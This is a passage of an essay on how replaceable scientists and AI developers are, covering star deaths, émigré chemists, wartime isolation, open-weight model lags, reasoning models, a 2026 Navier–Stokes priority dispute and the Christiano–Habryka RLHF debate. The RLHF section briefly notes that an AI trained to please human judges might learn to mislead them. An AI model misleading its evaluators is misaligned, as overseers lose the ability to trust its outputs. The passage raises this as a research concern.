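On this evidence, other people could replace the amount of work a star contributed, but the work they did was different. The newcomers' total output did not increase, so the papers they added to the star's field took the place of papers they would have written on other subjects.

The timing of the deaths limits what we can learn from them about the effect of removing a whole career. The median star died at 61, after making the discoveries that had made them a star. The experiment therefore removes only the last years of a career, as in the hypothetical case where Bell dies in 1876 and leaves his apparatus behind. Most of the increase in outsiders' papers came from the fields of stars who died younger. Counts of papers also can't show what happened to any particular discovery. If Herskowitz would have found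 something important in 2005, we can't tell from an 8.6% rise in other people's papers whether someone else found it.

### Scientists dismissed by the Nazis

On April 7, 1933, the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) counts 535 professors and lecturers in chemistry at German and Austrian universities, of whom 93, or 17%, lost their posts by 1941. Most of the 93 were Jewish, and most of the rest had a Jewish spouse. The government dismissed them for reasons unrelated to the promise of their research, and some departments lost many more people than others.

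*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared these losses of scientists with the damage from Allied bombing. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop lasted. When it lost 10% of its buildings and equipment, output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered.

Losing people does not always have so large an effect, however. According to Moser and colleagues, Waldinger's other research traces the departments' lasting decline to the lower quality of the scientists they hired afterwards, rather than to any effect on the work of the colleagues who remained. Doctoral students did suffer when their departments lost professors. An eminent scientist may therefore affect a department for decades by attracting and training other good scientists, and a count of that scientist's own discoveries would not include this.

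The loss to German departments also doesn't measure the loss to the world, because many of the dismissed scientists continued working abroad. Of the 93 chemists, 26 went on to work in the United States and another 26 in Britain. Moser and colleagues looked for the influence of those who went to the United States on inventors there. They found 60 patent classes in which these émigrés had patented, and 106 others in which only other German and Austrian chemists had. They then counted US inventors' patents in each class, excluding the émigrés' own.

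| Average patents by US inventors, per class and year | 1920 to 1932 | 1933 to 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Classes with other German chemists' patents only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The difference between the two changes is about 108 patents per class per year. It drops to 75 after controlling for other influences, such as each class's age and number of foreign patents, which is 31% of the average in the comparison classes.

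The émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. The researchers therefore used the patents that dismissed chemists had taken out before 1933, when they had no reason to think about American prospects. These patents help to predict which classes the émigrés worked in later, and an estimate based only on those predictions gives an increase of 71%. This estimate may be larger than the earlier one because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

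The 31% estimate is uncertain. When the researchers allowed each patent class to continue its own earlier trend, many of the yearly effects were no longer statistically significant, and they acknowledge that their main estimates may be too high. Crediting the whole increase to 26 professors would also be wrong, since refugees in more junior positions were working in the same fields.

The increase came from new inventors entering the émigrés' fields, not from established ones patenting more. Most of the entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes, which Moser and colleagues take as a sign that invention grew overall instead of moving from one class to another. That inference is reasonable within these classes, but the entrants might otherwise have invented something in a different industry. An estimate of the world's gain would also have to subtract whatever the émigrés and their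 students would have invented in Germany if it had let the émigrés stay.

### Science divided by the First World War

Wars can also cut scientists off from knowledge while leaving most of them at work. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the date stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure how long they took to arrive. A German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept German scientists out of at least half of all international conferences until 1926.

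From 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from the author's own country. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before, so they had probably not seen the newer ones, rather than read them and refused to cite them.

The two sides also began to work on different topics. Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers using software that recognises related words, such as "manifold" and "topology". For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from the author's own country and the most similar from the other side. After 1914, similarity to the other side's work fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to work from the author's own country, while similarity to foreign allies' work showed no clear change. The relative fall was largest during the boycott, at 0.53,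 and was still 0.43 between the end of the boycott and 1930.

If scientists in Berlin and Paris moved to less similar topics once they could no longer read each other's papers, then they had worked on similar problems before the war partly because they could read them. Some of the multiples that Ogburn and Merton took as evidence of inevitability may therefore have depended on scientists reading each other's work. But titles show a paper's topic rather than its results, and a few years of separation cannot show whether either side would have permanently missed what the other found.

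Isolation also reduced output, especially for scientists who had depended on the best foreign work. American biochemists had relied on leading research from the other side, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' annual output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%.

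Iaria and colleagues came closer to measuring technology by looking for scientific words that had never appeared in a paper's title before, such as "isotope" and "magnetron" (a vacuum tube later used in radar). They searched for these words in 2.5 million US patents granted between 1920 and 1979. Scientists who had lost access to the research they relied on introduced fewer new words that later appeared in patents. This does not establish that any technology was delayed, because the measure counts a word only for the scientists who introduced it. If a biochemist in Boston did not introduce a word, someone in Berlin may have done so instead.

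### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet mathematicians were isolated for much longer. In 1936 a political campaign accused Nikolai Luzin, a prominent Moscow mathematician, of saving his main results for foreign journals. His colleagues responded by publishing almost exclusively in Russian and in Soviet journals. The authorities also restricted travel and opened letters from abroad.

Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, show that Soviet and American mathematicians had come to focus on different fields by the late 1980s. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one. In statistics, they published only 0.06 for every American paper.

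They attribute much of the difference to a few people. Andrey Kolmogorov founded a school of probability in Moscow that attracted the teenage prodigy Vladimir Arnold, who later started a new branch of geometry. The United States had no such pair, and did far less in those areas than the size of its mathematical community would suggest. But it had John Milnor and Raoul Bott, whose students produced work on higher-dimensional shapes that had no Soviet equivalent. This looks like path dependence, with students following teachers for several generations. Some of the differences had other causes. The Soviet Union spent less on fields that needed equipment, such as computing, and one American mathematician with Soviet contacts thought people there avoided statistics because handling sensitive data was politically dangerous.

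A different emphasis does not prove that either side lacked results it wanted. A 1990 newspaper interview with the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, which Clancy quotes, is better evidence. One problem had stumped Diaconis for 20 years, and he had asked everyone in America who seemed likely to know how to solve it. He then asked a visiting Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. So a capable person can look for a result for two decades without finding it, which is consistent with Clancy's estimate that more than half of ordinary ideas would still be missing after that long. But this is only one anecdote, and a reporter writing about the benefits of Soviet visitors would naturally have chosen a striking one.

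After 1992, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and a large share settled in the United States. Borjas and Doran found that total American output changed little, because the émigrés' papers roughly made up for a decline among the American mathematicians whose work most resembled theirs. Those Americans published less than expected, and more of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. If the émigrés had brought a large stock of unknown mathematics, total output might have surged.

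This is nearly the opposite of what happened with the chemists, perhaps because one study counted papers and the other counted patents. Universities have a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages, so when a Soviet mathematician got a post or published a paper, an American often did not. The patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants. The number of papers could therefore have stayed steady even if their content improved a lot.

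### Opened patents and wartime money

After the First World War, the United States removed a legal barrier by letting American firms use patents that belonged to enemy owners. According to Moser and colleagues, earlier work by Moser and Voena found that patents by American inventors then rose by 20% in the narrow areas of chemistry affected. Iaria and colleagues date the increase to the 1930s, more than ten years after the war. The delay suggests that American firms had lacked more than permission and still had to learn how to make the products.

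In the best-known American example, the Bell System, a telephone monopoly, settled a 1956 antitrust suit by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2017) estimated that this increased later inventions building on those patents by 17% over five years, mainly because of young and small companies. It found no increase in telecommunications equipment, where Bell still controlled the market. The patents had therefore been limiting invention in some industries, but free licensing was not enough to increase it in Bell's own.

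*America, Jump-Started* (2023), by Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, studies an increase in research funding. During the Second World War, the US government paid companies and universities for research on an unprecedented scale, in fields such as radar and electronics. The places and fields that received the most money continued to produce more patents for decades after the war, so the spending had a lasting effect on what Americans invented and where.

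The effect on the total number of inventions is harder to estimate, because the comparison places may have changed too. Suppose a funded city gains ten inventors, all from a city that received no funding. The difference between the two cities shifts by twenty inventors in the funded city's favor, but the country has the same number of inventors as before.

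## Repeated discoveries and lags among AI developers

No outside event has suddenly removed a leading AI company, so economists can't measure the effect of such a loss as they have measured the effect of scientists' deaths on their fields. But AI developers match one another's results often enough that researchers can measure how long it takes them. Because followers can copy from the leader, these lags may be very different from the delays that would have occurred if the leader had never existed.

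### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

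Kimi was only 64 days behind when it came out on November 4. Its lag then grew by a day every day, so lags measured on release days are shorter than the average lag over time.

The lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on the skill. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a similar lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On a general index of capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months for the length of task a model can handle. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so at any given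 moment they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

Estimates of how far open models lag can double depending on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Some open-weight developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case the private tests are the better guide.

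These figures all compare the best open model with the best closed one, so they are more relevant to losing every closed developer than to losing one. If Anthropic alone had never existed, OpenAI and Google would still have been building models, and the delay would probably have been shorter.

Gaps between the closed developers are harder to measure. OpenAI recently published a curve of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's curve. If both companies had measured loss on the same text, the two curves would show the lag in months. But that lag would leave out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Release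 dates are also an imperfect measure of the gap because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Why a lag is not an expected delay

A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). Even a leader that reveals only that it has succeeded shows rivals that the thing can be done, as the Chinese report did for Bellcore in the superconductor race. This help makes the follower's lag shorter than the delay would have been without the leader.

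The lag between a leader and its rivals can also be longer than the delay there would have been without the leader. A rival may already have the same result but not release it, as happened with chatbots before ChatGPT, or the leader's success may keep a rival that was close behind from finishing its own work.

Suppose developer A releases a model in January 2030, and the first public model to match it comes from developer B in May. The lag is four months in every row of this table.

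| What A's rivals were doing | When somebody would have had such a model without A | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| B had no such project and copied A's published method | January 2031 | 12 months |
| B had a project, and A's success persuaded it to spend more | July 2030 | 6 months |
| C was due to finish in March but gave up when A succeeded | March 2030 | 2 months |
| B finished in February but held its model back until May | February 2030 | 1 month |

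If B would have held its model back until May anyway, the public would still have waited four months for it. The delay therefore also depends on whether it is measured by when someone had the model or by when people could use it. Distinguishing these cases requires dated records of what the rivals were working on in January and what they knew, because release dates alone are not enough.

### DanNet and AlexNet

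Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a convolutional network (a type of neural network suited to images), and trained it on graphics chips. In the autumn of 2012 it won an image-recognition contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had done the same more than a year earlier. Their network, now known as DanNet, won a contest for recognising traffic signs in August 2011 and made fewer mistakes than the human testers. Both teams drew on public knowledge. Researchers had been training convolutional networks since the late 1980s, and in 2007 the chip maker Nvidia had released software that made its graphics chips much easier to use for other calculations.

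The Toronto team knew about the Swiss work by the time it wrote its paper, which cites two of Cireșan's papers and compares AlexNet's structure with one of his designs. But AlexNet didn't necessarily depend on DanNet, since Krizhevsky had been training convolutional networks on small images since at least 2010.

DanNet is strong evidence that somebody would have trained convolutional networks on graphics chips without the Toronto team. It is weaker evidence about when somebody would have won the ImageNet contest with one, because ImageNet had over a million training images instead of tens of thousands. Most of the leading entries in the following year's contest used convolutional networks, but those teams had all seen AlexNet win. The Swiss group behind DanNet had not entered the ImageNet contest, but it was close enough that a delay of one to a few years seems more likely than a decade.

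### Reasoning models after o1

The Swiss and Toronto teams at least began their work separately. Independence is more doubtful for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. On January 20, 2025, two Chinese companies released models that roughly matched o1 in mathematics, DeepSeek with R1 and Moonshot with Kimi k1.5. That was 130 days later, the same as the lag that Raschka gives for R1. (Google released an experimental reasoning model on December 19, 2024, a gap of 98 days between two closed developers.)

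Before OpenAI released o1, much of what other developers needed to build a similar model was already public. Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. In February 2024, DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method that it had applied to mathematics problems and would later use for R1.

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, and it hid the model's full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons. But it announced that o1 had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. Rivals therefore knew which approach was worth funding. DeepSeek's paper credits the o1 models as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and Moonshot's paper compares its model with o1 throughout.

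DeepSeek may have benefited directly from OpenAI's models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek trained on those models' outputs. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

The two Chinese teams reported that much the same simple method worked. They mostly rewarded correct final answers, and did not need to score each step or search through many lines of reasoning. Since they published at the same time, neither could have learned this from the other's paper, so the method would have become public even if one of them had not published. But both knew about o1, so, like the six groups that used CRISPR in eukaryotic cells after the 2012 article, they are poor evidence of what would have happened without their shared source. DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics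 is better evidence, and it makes a delay of many years without o1 unlikely.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Independence can be hard to establish even when both sides' dates are known to the day. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a $1 million Millennium Prize Problem asks whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the fluid reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid in a blowup. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity.

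| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, obtain a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumour that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and sets the new model to work on all the open ones |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents find a blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force |
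| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their Euler result |
| September 8 | OpenAI releases its Navier–Stokes proof |

The two announcements came only 12 hours apart, according to Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year extending a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and had used AI heavily in that work. The method depends on the outside force, which most experts had left out of the problem because they assumed it made no difference, as Scientific American explains. Buckmaster was therefore suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used a force. He said almost nobody else he knew was working that way, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. He had also put all the pair's drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them and got no answer. But he added that he did not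 know whether OpenAI had used his data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI gives its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It had given separate groups of agents every official version of the problem, with and without a force. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem without a force. The company then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, where the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and it recognises their priority on the Euler problem with a force.

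By OpenAI's own account, however, its result was not strictly independent, because the company began work after hearing that somebody had succeeded. The rumour was exaggerated, since the pair had solved the Euler problem and not the Navier–Stokes one, but it still suggested that a solution was possible. "We were curious if ours could do it too," wrote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The company said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, which is a lot to spend without some reason to think it could succeed.

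It is much less clear whether OpenAI got anything more than encouragement. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, though the company says the proofs differ significantly. The method could have come from the pair's drafts, or equally from the public work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

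OpenAI changed its statements about the drafts. It first said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI said a day later that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Those two months include the August 15 breakthrough but not most of the year of work before it. The dates can't settle whether the pair's work influenced the model, since OpenAI began training it two weeks after the breakthrough. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

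The pair's later work suggests how much longer a solution would have taken without OpenAI. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no force, and with Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations. A Navier–Stokes blowup without a force also answers the prize question, because zero is a smooth force. Terence Tao reported these results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on November 20, 76 days after OpenAI's agents had finished. If the pair would have worked just as fast without OpenAI, a solution would have come at most eleven weeks later.

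Without OpenAI's results, they might have been slower, because from September they knew that a blowup with a force existed and that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem without a force. They might also have been faster, because they had little reason to finish a forced Navier–Stokes proof once OpenAI had published its own. On September 7, Tao had written in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that their method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes and that success looked feasible soon. This forecast is valuable because it predates OpenAI's announcement, but it may not have been independent of OpenAI's proof, since Tao had already spoken to Buckmaster, who had known about the proof since the day before.

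The delay without Buckmaster and Alpöge is harder to estimate. OpenAI was already testing its new model on mathematics and would probably have tried the Millennium problems before long, but it did not try them until it heard the rumour. Tao warned that "even the rumor of someone working on a massive problem" can now set off a huge AI effort, which gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. If Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had kept their ideas secret, both teams might have taken much longer.

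### Algorithms and computing power

How easily others could replace a team also depends on the resources its work requires. AI models improve because developers train them with more computing power, and because better algorithms achieve the same result with less. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues put many tests on a common scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year, which means their efficiency doubles every 4.6 months. A developer with half the leader's computing power could therefore match the leader's current model after 4.6 months, if it had access to the same improvements. Several of the measured lags are close to this, though that may be a coincidence.

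In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of these gains. By an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. After removing important innovations from small models and adding published estimates for others, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of recurrent network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. Including that growth, they could account for a gain of 6,930-fold.

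This makes it impossible to divide progress neatly between algorithms and computing power. Suppose a new algorithm is twice as efficient as the old one on a small computer, but 20 times as efficient on a computer 1,000 times as powerful. A developer who adopts both gains a factor of 20,000. The gain would be 1,000 without the new algorithm, so the algorithm contributed a factor of 20. The gain would be 2 without the larger computer, so the computer contributed a factor of 10,000. The product of these contributions is 200,000, ten times the actual gain, for the same reason that smoking and alcohol together accounted for 142% of the cancers in the earlier example.

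Kaplan has better data than outsiders, at least about Anthropic. He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reader replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing power used for Claude have typically been too high. If outsiders make the same mistake about other companies, they will underestimate how fast algorithms are improving.

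If progress came mostly from computing power, a leading company's main contribution would be its money and chips, and another company could do much the same with them. Removing the company would then matter mainly if its investors would not have funded another AI developer.

If algorithms account for a large share of AI progress, that makes a team harder to replace only if others would be slow to find the same algorithms. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so every later developer could use it, and removing one of those developers would not have taken it away from the rest. The effect of removing its inventors might have been much larger, depending on how soon someone else would have found something as good. Computing power still matters when a team has good algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a team that cannot afford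 large experiments may never learn which of its ideas work at scale.

Unpublished algorithms could make a company less replaceable, but outsiders can't tell whether its rivals have them too. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals lack some of this knowledge. But some of them may have made the same discoveries and kept them secret for the same reason, in which case any list of repeated discoveries would omit them.

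## The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

Outsiders can trace the development of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because its developers published most of the steps, whereas they can only guess at the algorithms that AI companies keep secret. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Researchers who worried about the dangers of AI did much of the early work. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who had led much of the work at OpenAI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and shares that worry, argued over whether the work had brought dangerous AI closer. Both gave numerical estimates, so readers can see where they disagree.

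### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This does not make it good at following instructions, because the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. RLHF changes the model in three steps.

First, the model writes two or more replies to the same request, and a person picks the best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used choices rather than scores because people found it hard to score consistently.

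Second, developers train another model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

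Third, the language model practises. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model can score far more replies than people could ever read. But it is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, so the language model may drift towards nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

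r - β log(p_new / p_old)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the reply before and after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, making a reply ten times as likely costs 0.23 points.

Before applying RLHF, developers usually have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, is the main candidate for what companies would have used without RLHF.

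### Who developed it

Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have invented the idea, and cited research on learning from human ratings going back to 2011. They said their algorithm took "the same basic approach" as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Those papers dealt with simple tasks, and the 2017 paper made the approach work with deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games or simulated robots and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of such comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

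Christiano recalls that he also tried the method on language in mid-2017, but that the prototype did not look promising enough to expand. By 2019 several groups were training language systems on human reactions. In July, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) trained chatbots on signs that users were enjoying a conversation, such as how long they kept talking. In September, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) fitted a reward model to people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train two summarising programs. The same month, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI did much the same with GPT-2, an early large language model, and described *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* as "concurrent work".

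OpenAI then applied RLHF to larger models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to instructions of all kinds and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By then, Anthropic and DeepMind had also trained chatbots with RLHF. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe DeepMind's chatbot, Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

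The same people turn up in many of these teams.

| Work | Where | Links to earlier teams |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | |
| Jaques and colleagues, July 2019 | MIT | No shared authors, but cites the 2017 paper |
| Böhm and colleagues, September 2019 | Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan | No shared authors, and does not cite the 2017 paper |
| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | OpenAI | Three authors of the 2017 paper |
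| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI | Six of the nine authors worked on OpenAI's 2019 paper |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | OpenAI | Two authors of the 2017 paper and four of the 2020 paper |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Anthropic | Many staff came from OpenAI |
| Glaese and colleagues, September 2022 | DeepMind | The last author, Geoffrey Irving, worked on OpenAI's 2019 paper |

The paper by Böhm and colleagues is the best evidence of independent invention. They combined a reward model with reinforcement learning in the same month as OpenAI, and suggested using the method for translation and dialogue. They did not cite the 2017 work, though they may still have known of it. Their tests were small. In one, three people compared summaries of 20 articles and preferred the version trained on human ratings for 75% of them. Like Lilienfeld's patent on the transistor, the paper is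 good evidence that somebody else would have had the idea, but weak evidence of when they would have built a popular chatbot with it.

The MIT paper is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback was inevitable. Jaques and colleagues knew of the 2017 method but chose another because they thought asking people to rate outputs by hand "does not scale".

### Christiano's defence and Habryka's reply

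Christiano argued that somebody was certain to build RLHF once it became commercially important. His team built it earlier to start on the problems that come next. For example, an AI trained to please human judges might learn to mislead them, and researchers can study this much better once they have such a system. Some proposed remedies also build on RLHF, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person decide who is right. He wrote that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper difficulties.

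He also thought that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because imitation worked nearly as well. In a footnote he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so it deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. That success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which he estimated had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He also did not accept that others would have built RLHF anyway. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic,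 which he did not count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI.

Both of those statements need correcting. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, so the gap was nearly two and a half years. The longer gap supports Habryka's argument in one way, because rivals had an extra year to build RLHF. But OpenAI also had an extra year to improve the underlying model, and Christiano says GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was significantly more capable than GPT-3.

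Habryka also overlooked Sparrow, which DeepMind had described two months before ChatGPT came out. But Sparrow does not show that an unconnected laboratory would have built RLHF, because Irving had come from OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had helped to write the 2017 paper. A narrower version of Habryka's claim still holds: every known team that had trained a large chatbot with RLHF by ChatGPT's release had links to the original group.

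### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, including what companies like Google spend internally. An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of that. Christiano had at first called the $10 billion unreasonable, but accepted it once he understood how broadly Habryka was counting.

If AI progress is proportional to investment, one year of the extra money saves 2–5% of 52 weeks, or 1.0 to 2.6 weeks. If progress grows only with the square root of investment, the same money saves 0.5 to 1.3 weeks. Christiano similarly guessed that one year of extra investment would save less than a week. Overall, he thought that powerful AI would have arrived 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

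Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building powerful AI than most AI investment does, and so would do three to five times as much to speed it up. Multiplying 1.0–2.6 weeks by three to five gives 3–13 weeks, which accounts for most of the gap between the two men's estimates. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than the investment figures suggest, which accounts for the rest. Neither had data on the multiplier, and Habryka said he was very uncertain about it.

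The estimates in this exchange also remove different things from history.

| What is missing | How much later powerful AI arrives | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |
| RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT's success | At least 4–8 weeks | Implied by Habryka, who gave RLHF at least half the credit |

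It would therefore be a mistake to set Christiano's few days against Habryka's two to four months.

Christiano doubted that one product could matter so much. He thought that if ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion, then its effect and those of OpenAI's existence, better chips, the transformer and so on would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later pointed out a weakness in this objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up to the square of the typical variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

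His stronger objection was that ChatGPT had caused a sensation because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 had set off the same boom, all the later investment would have come 15 weeks later. Powerful AI would have been delayed by less than that, because existing projects would have continued in the meantime. To defend the upper end of his range, Habryka would have to argue that GPT-4 alone would have caused a smaller or slower boom, or that ChatGPT permanently changed who was competing to build powerful AI.

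### Would imitation have been enough?

Without RLHF, OpenAI could have trained a chatbot by supervised fine-tuning on good example conversations. Christiano thought the public would have received it in much the same way. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and he thought this mattered more than how OpenAI had trained it. Habryka thought that writing enough good examples would have been much harder, and that training on them would not have stopped the chatbot from saying offensive things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

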